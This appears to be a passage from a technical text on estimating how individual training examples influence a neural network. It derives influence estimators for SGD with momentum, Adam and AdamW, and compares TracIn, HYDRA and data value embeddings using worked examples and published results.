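The best look-ahead at the lowest learning rate was 25, the largest value tested, so the true best may be longer. Within the tested range, a hundredfold drop in the learning rate lengthened the best look-ahead only fivefold.

Deng and colleagues attribute the pattern to accumulating linearisation error, which would produce it. But their scores also use the gradient of the validation loss at the current parameters to estimate an effect $K$ steps later. That gradient becomes outdated faster at a high learning rate, which would also favour a short look-ahead. Recomputing the validation gradient at the later parameters would help separate the two causes.

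In four settings, choosing data during training by looking 2 to 10 steps ahead matched or beat scoring examples over a full earlier run and then retraining on the best ones. Two of the settings used a language model of about a billion parameters. Deng and colleagues again attribute the result to accumulated error. However, the retrained model follows a different trajectory, so full-run scores could be a poor guide even if they were exact. Deng and colleagues expect full-run scores to remain competitive when the learning rate is small, training is short or examples are selected late in fine-tuning.

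## Momentum, Adam and other optimisers

The SGD-influence estimator assumes plain SGD, in which each update depends only on the current parameters and the current batch. Most neural networks are trained with optimisers that also store averages of past gradients. Leaving out an example then changes these averages as well as the parameters, and the changed averages affect later updates. The propagation matrix $I-\eta_tH_t$ carries forward only the change in the parameters.

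### Momentum

SGD with momentum moves the parameters along a decaying sum of past gradients, called the velocity. With $g_t$ for the batch gradient, $r_t$ for the velocity and $\mu$ for a constant that is often 0.9, the update is

$$r_t=\mu r_{t-1}+g_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t r_t.$$

Let $q=\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_s)/|S_s|$ be what example $j$ contributes to the batch gradient at step $s$. Leaving it out changes the velocity by $-q$ and the parameters by $\eta_s q$. The plain-SGD formula includes only the second change. To follow both, write $d_t$ for the parameter difference, as before, and $c_t$ for the velocity difference. Linearising the later gradients gives

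$$\begin{pmatrix}d_{t+1}\\c_t\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}I-\eta_tH_t&-\eta_t\mu I\\H_t&\mu I\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}d_t\\c_{t-1}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *HYDRA*, tracked the same two quantities as derivatives with respect to an example's weight.

Where the loss has no curvature, the missing gradient would have moved the parameters again at every later update, by $\mu$ times as much each time. With $\mu=0.9$ and a constant learning rate, the total effect approaches ten times what the plain formula gives. The factor is 1 for examples in the last batch, 1.9 for those in the batch before and close to 10 for those in early batches, so including it can change the ranking of examples.

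With curvature, momentum can also reverse the sign. The table uses a curvature of 1, a learning rate of 0.5, $\mu=0.5$ and $q=1$. The loss is quadratic, so the two-part system is exact.

| Later updates | True parameter difference | Plain-SGD formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 4 | −0.125 | 0.031 |

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses this system, with weight decay added, to estimate the effect of skipping a whole stage of training. It compares the results with an adapted version of Wang and colleagues' data value embeddings, which assume plain SGD. A data value embedding is a vector stored for one use of a training example, and its dot product with a test gradient estimates that use's influence. On handwritten digits, the two methods' average correlations with retraining were almost equal, at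 0.946 and 0.942. On three harder tasks with three stages each, the momentum version agreed better with retraining in eight of nine cases. The gap was largest for the last training stage of a task to classify whether the person in a photograph is blonde, where the momentum version's correlation was 0.84 and the embeddings' was 0.42.

These correlations are only indirect evidence about single training examples. They are computed across test examples, so they measure whether the estimator finds the test examples that a stage affected, not whether it ranks training examples correctly. Retraining also restarted the optimiser at the start of each later stage, which erased the stored velocity that the estimator carries forward.

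### Adam and AdamW

Adam keeps two moving averages for each parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square. AdamW adds weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. Numbering the first update $t=1$ and treating each parameter separately, the rule is

$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_t\Big(\lambda\theta_t+\frac{\hat m_t}{\kappa+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\Big),\qquad \hat m_t=\frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad \hat v_t=\frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

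Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weight decay, and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, and the divisions by $1-\beta^t$ correct for that.

The plain-SGD formula can fail badly on Adam's first update. At $t=1$, $\hat m_1$ is the batch gradient and $\hat v_1$ is its square, so the parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate $\eta$, whatever the size of the gradient. Suppose the batch gradient is 4 and one example contributes 1 of it. Without that example the gradient is 3, and the parameter moves almost the same distance. But the plain-SGD formula predicts that removing the example changes the parameter by $+\eta$, which is as large as the whole update.

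The removal does change the two averages. The next table continues the example with $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.95$, no weight decay and a second batch gradient of 1. The second gradient is the same in both runs because the parameters are still the same.

| | With the example | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch gradient, update 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Parameter change, update 1 | $-\eta$ | $-\eta$ |
| Average gradient $m_1$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
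| Average squared gradient $v_1$ | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Batch gradient, update 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter change, update 2 | $-0.84\eta$ | $-0.88\eta$ |

After two updates, the true difference is $-0.04\eta$. If the second batch's loss has no curvature, the plain-SGD formula still gives $+\eta$, which is 25 times too large and has the wrong sign. The example raised the average squared gradient, which shortened the second step.

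### Deriving AdamW-influence

Under plain SGD, removing an example's gradient is equivalent to adding a small vector to the parameters, but under AdamW it also changes the running averages of the gradient and its square. Deng and colleagues therefore replace the gradient $g_s$ with $g_s-\varepsilon q$ and follow the effect through the parameters and both averages. Their estimator, AdamW-influence, uses the derivative at $\varepsilon=0$ to extrapolate to full removal at $\varepsilon=1$, as the plain estimator does.

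Let a dot mark a derivative with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. At the step that uses the example, the two averages change at the rates

$$\dot m_s=-(1-\beta_1)q,\qquad \dot v_s=-2(1-\beta_2)g_sq.$$

The factor $2g_s$ comes from differentiating the square. Next, define how strongly the update responds to each average:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{(1-\beta_1^t)(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa)},\qquad \omega_t=\frac{\hat m_t}{2(1-\beta_2^t)\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\kappa)^2}.$$

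The parameters have not yet changed before this update, so the initial parameter change is

$$\dot\theta_{s+1}=-\eta_s(\alpha_s\dot m_s-\omega_s\dot v_s)=\eta_s\big[(1-\beta_1)\alpha_s-2(1-\beta_2)\omega_sg_s\big]q.$$

The first term is the effect through the average gradient, and the second is the effect through the average squared gradient. In the example above, both terms are 0.25 and cancel, which correctly gives no change after the first update.

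Deng and colleagues' printed formula for this initial change appears to omit the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$. Without them, the same example would give $-2.5\eta$ instead of zero. Their algorithm includes both factors, so this looks like a misprint rather than an error in their experiments. *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW* (Liu and Li, 2026) derives the same system with both factors included.

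At every later step, the batch gradient changes only because the parameters have changed, so $\dot g_t=H_t\dot\theta_t$. Differentiating AdamW's rule then gives

$$\begin{aligned}\dot m_t&=(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t+\beta_1\dot m_{t-1},\\ \dot v_t&=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t+\beta_2\dot v_{t-1},\\ \dot\theta_{t+1}&=\dot\theta_t-\eta_t(\lambda\dot\theta_t+\alpha_t\dot m_t-\omega_t\dot v_t).\end{aligned}$$

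These equations are linear in $\dot\theta$, $\dot m$ and $\dot v$, so we can stack the three vectors into a state of length $3p$ and multiply it by one matrix per update, as we did with the propagation matrix for plain SGD. The three equations need only one Hessian-vector product per update, $H_t\dot\theta_t$. A backward pass from a query also works, but it must use the transpose of each matrix because, unlike $I-\eta_tH_t$, these matrices are not symmetric.

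For the second update of the example, the system gives $-0.033\eta$, close to the true $-0.040\eta$. Part of the gap arises because the second average squares the gradient. Liu and Li show that the exact change in $v_s$ is $-2(1-\beta_2)g_sq+(1-\beta_2)q^2$, and the linear system drops the last term. In the example, it therefore gives a change in $v_s$ of −0.40 instead of −0.35. The error is large here because one training example supplies a quarter of the gradient. In a batch of 64 whose gradients are independent with mean zero, $q$ is typically about an eighth of $g_s$, and the dropped term is about 6% of the remaining term.

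### How much matching the optimiser helps

Deng and colleagues trained four models with AdamW and tested both formulas against reruns. In each rerun, they left one example out of one step and measured the change in loss on many validation examples. The scores are Spearman correlations between estimated and true changes across the removed examples, averaged over the validation examples.

Two of the models were the small fully connected and convolutional digit classifiers already described, with 200 removals each. The other two were language models, with 50 removals each. GPT-2 trained for three epochs on 512 blocks of Wikipedia text. Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, trained for one epoch on 512 instruction-following examples.

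| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain-SGD formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.0001 | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00005 | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
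| | 0.000002 | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in all twelve settings. The last column, which Deng and colleagues label "SGD-influence", is the data value embedding version. Like AdamW-influence, it replaces the Hessian with products of gradients. The table is therefore a fair test of the optimiser correction, but it doesn't show how Hara and colleagues' estimator, which uses exact Hessian-vector products, would have scored.

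Deng and colleagues also ran the reverse test, applying AdamW-influence to the small networks they had trained with plain SGD. At a learning rate of 0.001, it scored 0.05 and 0.04, against 0.71 and 0.81 for the plain formula. This supports the explanation that matching the formula to the optimiser matters, rather than the newer formula being better in general.

Relative gains can mislead: the largest, 500%, is the convolutional network's rise from 0.015 to 0.090, a correlation still too low to be of much use for ranking examples. That network was trained at a learning rate of 0.001, a common default for Adam. Longer training also reduces accuracy. With GPT-2 on longer blocks of text, doubling the number of updates from 48 to 96 lowered AdamW-influence's correlation from 0.67 to 0.33 at a learning rate of 0.0001, but only from 0.81 to 0.79 at 0.00001. One would expect this pattern if errors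 from linearising each update accumulate.

The Llama runs used gradient clipping, a common safeguard that caps the length of the gradient, and this may also help explain their scores. Whenever the cap applies, removing one example also rescales the rest of the batch's contribution. The derivation of AdamW-influence leaves out this effect.

For the fully connected network, Deng and colleagues also measured how much of the plain formula's absolute error is removed by correcting for the optimiser. The share was larger at lower learning rates and for examples used later in training, where linearisation error is small. However, at the lowest learning rate in the table, the correction raised the correlation only from 0.715 to 0.786. Much of the absolute error may therefore come from the scale of the estimates. Adam divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, so if this divisor is about 0.01 for every parameter,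 the plain formula's estimates are roughly 100 times too small but can still rank the examples well. The ranking becomes less accurate when the divisor differs between parameters.

The correction also helped with choosing training data during the run, where AdamW-influence beat the plain formula in all four of Deng and colleagues' settings. When they fine-tuned all of Llama's parameters and kept half of the candidate examples, test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 1.89 with AdamW-influence and 2.03 with the plain formula. When they trained only a small set of added parameters and kept 80% of the examples, the figures were 1.86 and 1.87, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. *OptiSelect* (2026) cites a similar finding that LESS, a method for selecting instruction-tuning data, chose better data for Adam-trained models when its scores took Adam's second average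 into account.

### One update and several updates later

A less compute-intensive correction accounts for Adam's rescaling at the step that uses the example, but doesn't track how the example affects later updates through Adam's running averages. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores examples this way, holding the optimiser's stored state fixed. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the actual effects of single Adam updates, compared with 0.84 for scores that assumed SGD.

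They also estimated each example's Shapley value, a weighted average of how much adding the example to different subsets of the data improves the model. They computed one set of values by repeatedly retraining with SGD and another by repeatedly retraining with Adam, and the two sets had a correlation of only 0.06. Some of that disagreement could be sampling noise. Comparing two sets of Adam values computed with different seeds would show how much.

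Even an exact score for one update leaves out the effects of later updates. Liu and Li compared pairs of AdamW runs that differed in one batch gradient and then used the same data. In two small image classifiers, they ranked such changes by their largest effect on a loss over the next 12 updates. The exact effect after one update had Spearman correlations of 0.55 and 0.57 with that ranking. The full linear system, which follows AdamW's averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, reached 0.89 and 0.76. In a simpler quadratic model, a change to the parameters alone had its largest effect after about 6 updates, a change to the average gradient after 16, and a change to the average squared gradient after 26.

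The linear system's error also scaled differently in the two classifiers. In the one with smooth units, halving the gradient change cut the error to about a quarter at every horizon, as it should for a first-order approximation. In the one with ReLU units, halving the change had the same effect after one update, but after 12 updates it only roughly halved the error. Liu and Li attribute this to units that switch on in one run and off in the other.

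For language models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, they found correlations of 0.71 to 0.83 over 8 updates, and the linear response had the right sign for 65 of 72 changes. They computed this response numerically from slightly perturbed runs, so the test supports linearisation over a short horizon but doesn't check the matrix formula. All of these tests replace a whole batch gradient and cover far fewer updates than a full training run.

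### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Some training methods change where the gradient is computed as well as how the optimiser uses it. Sharpness-aware minimisation first moves the parameters a short way in a direction that raises the batch loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. Removing an example therefore changes the temporary move as well as the gradient. *Attributing Data for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an estimator that sums the example's gradients at the temporarily moved parameters. It leaves out the change in the move and how the effect of removing the example propagates through later updates.

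The experiments provide little evidence of the estimator's accuracy for single examples, because they mostly compare the accuracy of whole models. After random examples were removed from CIFAR-10, a model edited with the estimator and a retrained model both classified 95% of test images correctly. Removing a modest number of random examples usually changes accuracy little, so the unedited model might have scored just as well. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the edited model reached 72% and the retrained one 79%.

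## Approximating or omitting the Hessian

The SGD-influence estimator takes a lot of computation because of the propagation matrix $I-\eta_tH_t$. Each query needs its own backward pass, with a Hessian-vector product for every update. Three later methods also retrace the run but simplify this matrix. TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, ignores the effect of later updates. The fast version of HYDRA, by Chen and colleagues, keeps only the effect of weight decay. The data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues replace the Hessian with products of gradients.

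| Method | What carries a change through update $t$ | Where the test gradient comes from |
|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence estimator | $I-\eta_tH_t$ | The final model |
| TracIn | Nothing | The model at the time of each use |
| HYDRA, fast version | $(1-\eta_t\lambda)I$, with weight decay $\lambda$ | The final model |
| Data value embedding | $I-\eta_tG_t$, with $G_t$ built from gradients | The final model |

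### No propagation: TracIn

TracIn follows the loss on a test example $z'$ during training. If each batch holds one example, any change in the test loss during an update comes from the example used there. The ideal score of training example $z$ adds up the falls in test loss at the updates that used it:

$$\sum_{t:\,z_t=z}\big[\ell(z';\theta_t)-\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})\big].$$

The scores of all training examples sum to the fall in test loss between the start and end of training, because the intermediate losses cancel.

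The ideal score requires the test example to be known during training, and it can't divide a batch's effect among its members. Garima and colleagues therefore use a first-order approximation, which gives each example in a batch the share

$$\frac{\eta_t}{|S_t|}\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t).$$

The practical version computes these dot products only at a few saved models, called checkpoints. It assumes that between checkpoints, the run uses each example once and keeps the learning rate constant.

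The SGD-influence estimator has the same form, but it uses the vector $u_t$, which measures how sensitive the final loss is to a change just after update $t$. TracIn uses the gradient of the test loss at that moment instead. It therefore estimates how much the test loss fell when the run used the example, rather than how the final loss would differ without it. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) makes the same distinction, describing TracIn as treating the training set as fixed and following the model over time.

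The three-example run from the derivation of the estimator shows the difference. The parameter moves from 0 to 2, then to 1, then to 1.25, and the validation loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$.

| Example | Fall in validation loss at its update | Rise in final validation loss if left out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.00 | 1.59 |
| B | −1.50 | −1.03 |
| C | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sum | 2.97 | 1.03 |

A gets full credit for the first large improvement, even though later updates shrink the difference A made. The two columns match for C because no update follows it. The first-order version would give A a score of 6 instead of 4 because the step is too large for the approximation to be accurate.

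Garima and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is a worse measure of influence than TracIn when a dataset contains copies of an example. Deleting one copy may change almost nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal, whereas TracIn attributes to each copy the fall in loss at its own updates. This is a good reason to use TracIn to find out which examples a model learned from, but it doesn't imply that TracIn can predict the effect of deleting one.

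They also thought Hara and colleagues' use of the Hessian might help compute the ideal score, but considered that score impractical because it requires knowing the test example in advance. Hara and colleagues' method doesn't have this limitation, because its backward pass starts after training.

TracIn approximates its own target well. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, its first-order scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in test loss at single updates. The choice of checkpoints matters more. A single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full sum than the last checkpoint did, because gradients are small by the end. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that using only selected checkpoints may reduce accuracy.

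The main evidence that TracIn is useful comes from finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and ranked each training example by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions, with both methods restricted to the network's last layer. But TracIn's score for an example's influence on itself is a sum of its squared gradient lengths, weighted by the learning rate. Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, so the test doesn't show whether TracIn predicts the effect of removing an example.

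### Propagation without curvature: HYDRA

HYDRA does start from the effect of a removal. It gives example $i$ the weight $1/N+\varepsilon$ in the training loss and follows $\nu_t$, the derivative of the parameters with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon=0$. For gradient descent on the full dataset, with weight decay $\lambda$,

$$\nu_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\nu_t-\eta_tH_t\nu_t-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta_t),$$

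starting from zero. Here $H_t$ leaves out the curvature that weight decay itself adds. Removing the example means setting $\varepsilon=-1/N$, so $-\nu_T/N$ estimates the change in the final parameters. With mini-batches, the last term appears only when the batch contains the example, and it is multiplied by $N/|S_t|$. So far this is Hara and colleagues' sum over appearances, with weight decay added.

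The fast version drops the term $\eta_tH_t\nu_t$. Every later update then multiplies the derivative by $1-\eta_t\lambda$, regardless of the derivative's direction or the examples in the batch. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, $\lambda$ was 0.00002 and the learning rate started at 0.01. Even with their momentum of 0.9, weight decay removes at most about 3% of a change over 20 epochs. The fast version therefore approximately sums an example's gradients, weighted by the learning rate, and takes the dot product with the final test gradient. Apart from how it handles momentum, it differs from TracIn mainly in when it computes the test gradient.

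In the earlier example with a steady curvature of 1, less than 1% of a change remained after 100 updates, whereas the fast version would keep nearly all of it. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error for gradient descent without momentum. They assume that:

- the training loss is twice differentiable and its curvature is at most $L$ in size;
- the parameters converge;
- the learning rate stays positive and never rises, and $\eta_t\lambda$ is between 0 and 1;
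- the length of the true derivative stays below some constant $M$.

The error in the derivative is then less than

$$LM\,\frac{\eta_1}{\eta_t\lambda}.$$

Each update adds an error of at most $\eta_tLM$, and only weight decay shrinks old errors. At a constant learning rate, the total error is at most $LM/\lambda$. This bound is smaller than $M$, the most an estimate of zero could be off by, only if the curvature $L$ is smaller than the weight decay $\lambda$. With $L=1$ and Chen and colleagues' value of $\lambda$, the error bound is $50{,}000M$.

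According to a second theorem, the error vanishes if the learning rate decays exponentially. The proof relies on $(1-\eta_t\lambda)^t$ going to zero, but under this schedule it goes to one, because $\eta_t$ shrinks much faster than $t$ grows. The learning rates have a finite sum, so weight decay can remove only part of the early errors, and the error generally settles at a nonzero value.

The experiments are much more encouraging than the bound. Chen and colleagues tracked 500 Fashion-MNIST examples through 200 epochs of training a network with 61,706 parameters, using both the full recursion and a fast version that omits the Hessian. After the first 100 epochs, the fast version gave the wrong sign for 1.4% of examples on average and had a Spearman correlation of 0.986 with the full recursion. Influence functions gave the wrong sign for 13% and had a correlation of 0.82.

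These comparisons use the full recursion as the reference, not retraining. They show that the Hessian made little difference to the ranking in this network, but not whether either ranking was right. The comparison also favours HYDRA over influence functions, since the reference and the fast version use the same gradients from the same run.

Omitting Hessian-vector products cut the time needed to track 20,000 examples through one epoch of a larger image network from 49 hours to about 3 minutes. However, the slow version tracked every example forwards, so the gain over Hara and colleagues' backward pass would be far smaller for a single query. HYDRA's advantage is that it can reuse its vectors for any number of queries.

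Chen and colleagues also gave 80% of the training labels random wrong values, discarded the 80% of examples with the lowest scores and retrained:

| Dataset | No filtering | Influence functions | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.9% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78.5% | 63.2% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.4% | 42.1% | 72.0% |

With half of the labels wrong, HYDRA still improved test accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST it did slightly worse than no filtering (87.3% against 87.4%). The method can evidently separate good data from bad when there is a lot of bad data. But Chen and colleagues knew the share of wrong labels in advance, which nobody would in practice.

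### Curvature from products of gradients

Wang and colleagues keep a full matrix for each update but build it from gradients that training computes anyway. Let $g_{t,z}$ be the gradient of example $z$ at step $t$. In their notation, $\eta_t$ already includes the division by the batch size. In place of the batch's summed Hessian they use

$$G_t=\sum_{z\in S_t}g_{t,z}\,g_{t,z}^\top.$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that maps a vector $d$ to $g_{t,z}$ scaled by the dot product $g_{t,z}^\top d$.

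To derive the backward recursion, let $P_s$ be the product of all propagation matrices after step $s$, with $P_{T-1}=I$. The data value embedding for the use of example $z$ at step $s$ is $\phi_s(z)=\eta_sP_s\,g_{s,z}$. Going back one step adds one more matrix to the product:

$$P_{s-1}=P_s\Big(I-\eta_s\sum_{z\in S_s}g_{s,z}g_{s,z}^\top\Big)=P_s-\sum_{z\in S_s}\phi_s(z)\,g_{s,z}^\top.$$

The embeddings of batch $s$ are therefore all that is needed to move to batch $s-1$. Applying this from the end of training back to step $s$ gives

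$$\phi_s(z^*)=\eta_s\,g_{s,z^*}-\eta_s\sum_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\ \sum_{z\in S_t}\big(g_{t,z}^\top g_{s,z^*}\big)\,\phi_t(z).$$

The embedding of an example in the last batch is its gradient times the learning rate. For an earlier example, the recursion also subtracts a multiple of every later example's embedding, and the multiple depends on how well the two examples' gradients align. The calculation doesn't depend on the query, so the embeddings from one backward pass can be reused for every later query. The matrix $P_s$ has $p^2$ entries, so Wang and colleagues compress the gradients first when the model is large.

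Suppose the last batch holds one example, whose gradient $g$ has length 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. The example's embedding is $0.5g$. If the example one step earlier has the same gradient, its embedding is $0.5g-0.5\times1\times0.5g=0.25g$, so the later example has halved its influence. The same thing happened in the sequence 4, 1, 4, where the second 4 halved the influence of the first because it would make up for part of the first's absence. If the two gradients are perpendicular, the earlier example keeps its full influence.

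"Similar" here includes examples that push the model in the opposite direction, which reduce earlier influence just as much as near-copies do. If the later gradient is $-g$, the dot product and the later embedding both change sign, so the signs cancel and the earlier embedding is again $0.25g$.

Wang and colleagues used the embeddings to study when data matter most in training a 410-million-parameter language model. Average influence divided by the learning rate was very high briefly at the start, stayed low for a long stretch, then rose steadily towards the end. They attribute the early peak to very large gradients, and the later rise to the smaller amount of similar data still to come.

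An experiment that doesn't depend on the embeddings gives some support. Choosing better batches only in the first 2,000 updates and after update 20,000 worked almost as well as choosing them throughout. Choosing them only in the first 2,000 updates, under 4% of training, gave about half the gain. However, the model was trained with AdamW, which the embeddings don't account for.

### Outer products are not always curvature

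Wang and colleagues call $G_t$ a generalised Gauss–Newton approximation, but its usual name is the empirical Fisher. The usual Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's raw outputs and drops the curvature of those outputs as functions of the parameters. For cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, this matrix equals the Fisher information matrix, which averages the outer products over labels drawn from the model's predictions, whereas the empirical Fisher uses the labels in the data.

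*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) finds that this change makes the matrix considerably less useful as a measure of curvature. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) show that the empirical Fisher doesn't generally capture second-order information, and argue that the conditions under which it approaches the Fisher and the Hessian are unlikely to hold in practice.

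The difference between the Hessian and the squared gradient is easy to compute in a two-class model with one parameter. Let the raw output be $\theta$, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The loss is $-\log q$. Since the output is linear in $\theta$, the Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix both equal $q(1-q)$. The squared gradient is $(1-q)^2$.

| Probability of the correct label | Hessian and Gauss–Newton | Squared gradient |
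|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

The squared gradient is far smaller than the Hessian for a confident, correct prediction and far larger for a confident mistake, as on a mislabelled example. These errors cancel on average if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct, the average squared gradient is $0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.81=0.09$, which equals the Hessian. But a network that has memorised its training set makes almost no mistakes on it, so the errors don't cancel.

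Wang and colleagues justify their matrix by assuming that the predicted probability is nearly linear in the parameters, which lets them drop the term containing its second derivative. In the example with $q=0.99$, that term accounts for 99% of the curvature.

Even the correct Gauss–Newton matrix differs from a neural network's Hessian, because the network's raw outputs are not linear in its parameters. Neither this matrix nor the empirical Fisher can have negative eigenvalues, so they cannot represent directions in which an early parameter difference grows because the loss curves downwards. The empirical Fisher of a batch of 64 examples also has at most 64 directions of nonzero curvature, and the update does not alter a parameter difference orthogonal to them.

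### Four, 16 and 32 epochs

On MNIST, Shi and colleagues compared TracIn and data value embeddings with the true effects of removing examples, using batches of 100 and a learning rate of 0.1. They also tested the embeddings with their ACC correction, which restores the missing example's own curvature whenever that example reappears. The table gives Kendall's tau.

| Epochs | TracIn | Data value embedding | Embedding with ACC correction |
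|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 32 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The results are similar for the Jaccard index of the top 10% of examples, although TracIn was still slightly ahead of the uncorrected embeddings after 16 epochs, at 0.48 against 0.45. After 32 epochs, TracIn had fallen to 0.11, while the uncorrected embeddings were at 0.51.

Shi and colleagues attribute TracIn's collapse to its lack of a propagation matrix, which makes sense. A TracIn score is a running total, and the terms from the first epochs keep their full size even after later updates have erased most of their effect. As the network fits the data, new gradients add little to the total, so the ranking of examples hardly changes even though their true influences do. This alone would push tau towards zero. A negative value suggests that some examples that lowered the validation loss early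 on had begun to raise it, perhaps through overfitting, but the experiment doesn't test that.

They don't explain why TracIn, the simplest method, led at first. Four epochs leave few later updates to propagate through, so TracIn loses little by ignoring them, while a poor curvature estimate can be worse than none. The corrected embeddings point to one specific error. Without the ACC correction, an example's later appearances reduce its own estimated influence, and TracIn has no term that does this. The correction raised tau from 0.78 to 0.85, enough to overtake TracIn.

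The early lead is small, and it is unclear how many runs support it. Shi and colleagues describe the figures as means of five runs and give no spread. But 35 of the 36 Jaccard values in their comparison exactly match values that a single comparison of two rankings of 400 examples could produce, and 400 is the training-set size in their other MNIST test. Averages of five different runs would almost never match this often. The figures may come from one run, or from scores averaged over the runs before ranking. The collapse at 32 epochs is too large for this to matter much, but the gap of 0.04 at four epochs could easily be chance.

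The comparison also leaves out the SGD-influence estimator with exact Hessian-vector products, so it doesn't show how much using outer products instead reduces accuracy. Including HYDRA's fast version, which is also missing, would help show whether TracIn fails because it ignores curvature or because it uses outdated test gradients.

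## What must be stored

Hara and colleagues' backward pass computes gradients and Hessian-vector products at the parameters of every update, but ordinary training code overwrites those parameters. The program must therefore save them, along with each update's learning rate and the indices of the examples in its batch. If training crops images or otherwise alters examples at random, the program must also save the random seeds so that it can recreate the exact inputs.

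The parameters take up nearly all of the space. At four bytes per number, 64 batch indices take 256 bytes, while the 124 million parameters of a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 take about 0.5 GB. Storing those parameters at every update takes about 0.5 TB for 1,000 updates and would take 6.2 TB for 12,500, the number in Hara and colleagues' image experiment. Adam also keeps two running averages, each as long as the parameter vector, and *MAGIC* counts them as part of the state that each update changes. They raise the total to about 1.5 GB per update, or 1.5 TB per 1,000 updates.

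### Saving fewer parameters

When training lasts more than one epoch, the simplest way to store less is to retrace only the last epoch, as Hara and colleagues did. Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira (2021), in *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions*, give sizes for a small image network trained on 50,000 MNIST digits for 20 epochs, with batches of 32. Saving the parameters at every step takes 38.64 GB, while saving them only during the last epoch takes 1.932 GB. Retracing only that epoch also cuts the computation by a factor of 20.

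This version keeps only the last term of the sum over an example's appearances. It therefore estimates the effect of leaving the example out of the final epoch, and ignores whatever remains of its earlier uses. How much remains depends on the curvature. Suzuki and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.05 and about 1,563 updates per epoch. With these settings, almost none of a parameter change made before the last epoch remains at the end of it in a direction with a steady curvature of 1, while about 46% remains if the curvature is 0.01. Measuring how much less accurate this makes the estimate in a real network requires rerunning the training.

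Suzuki and colleagues save only the final parameters, $\theta_T$, which take 1.236 MB. Their backward loop still goes through the last epoch's batches in reverse and uses each learning rate, but it computes every gradient and Hessian-vector product at $\theta_T$ instead of at the parameters from each step. Their printed algorithm doesn't save the batches or learning rates, so the program must save them separately or regenerate them. The batch indices for one epoch take about 0.2 MB.

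Two copies of an example can still get different scores, because the loop carries their gradients through different numbers of updates. But averaging over the example's possible positions in the epoch gives something familiar. Suppose the epoch has $n$ updates at a constant learning rate $\eta$, and replace each batch Hessian with the average Hessian $H$ at $\theta_T$. The average estimated parameter change is then

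$$\frac1N\Big[I-(I-\eta H)^n\Big]H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_j;\theta_T).$$

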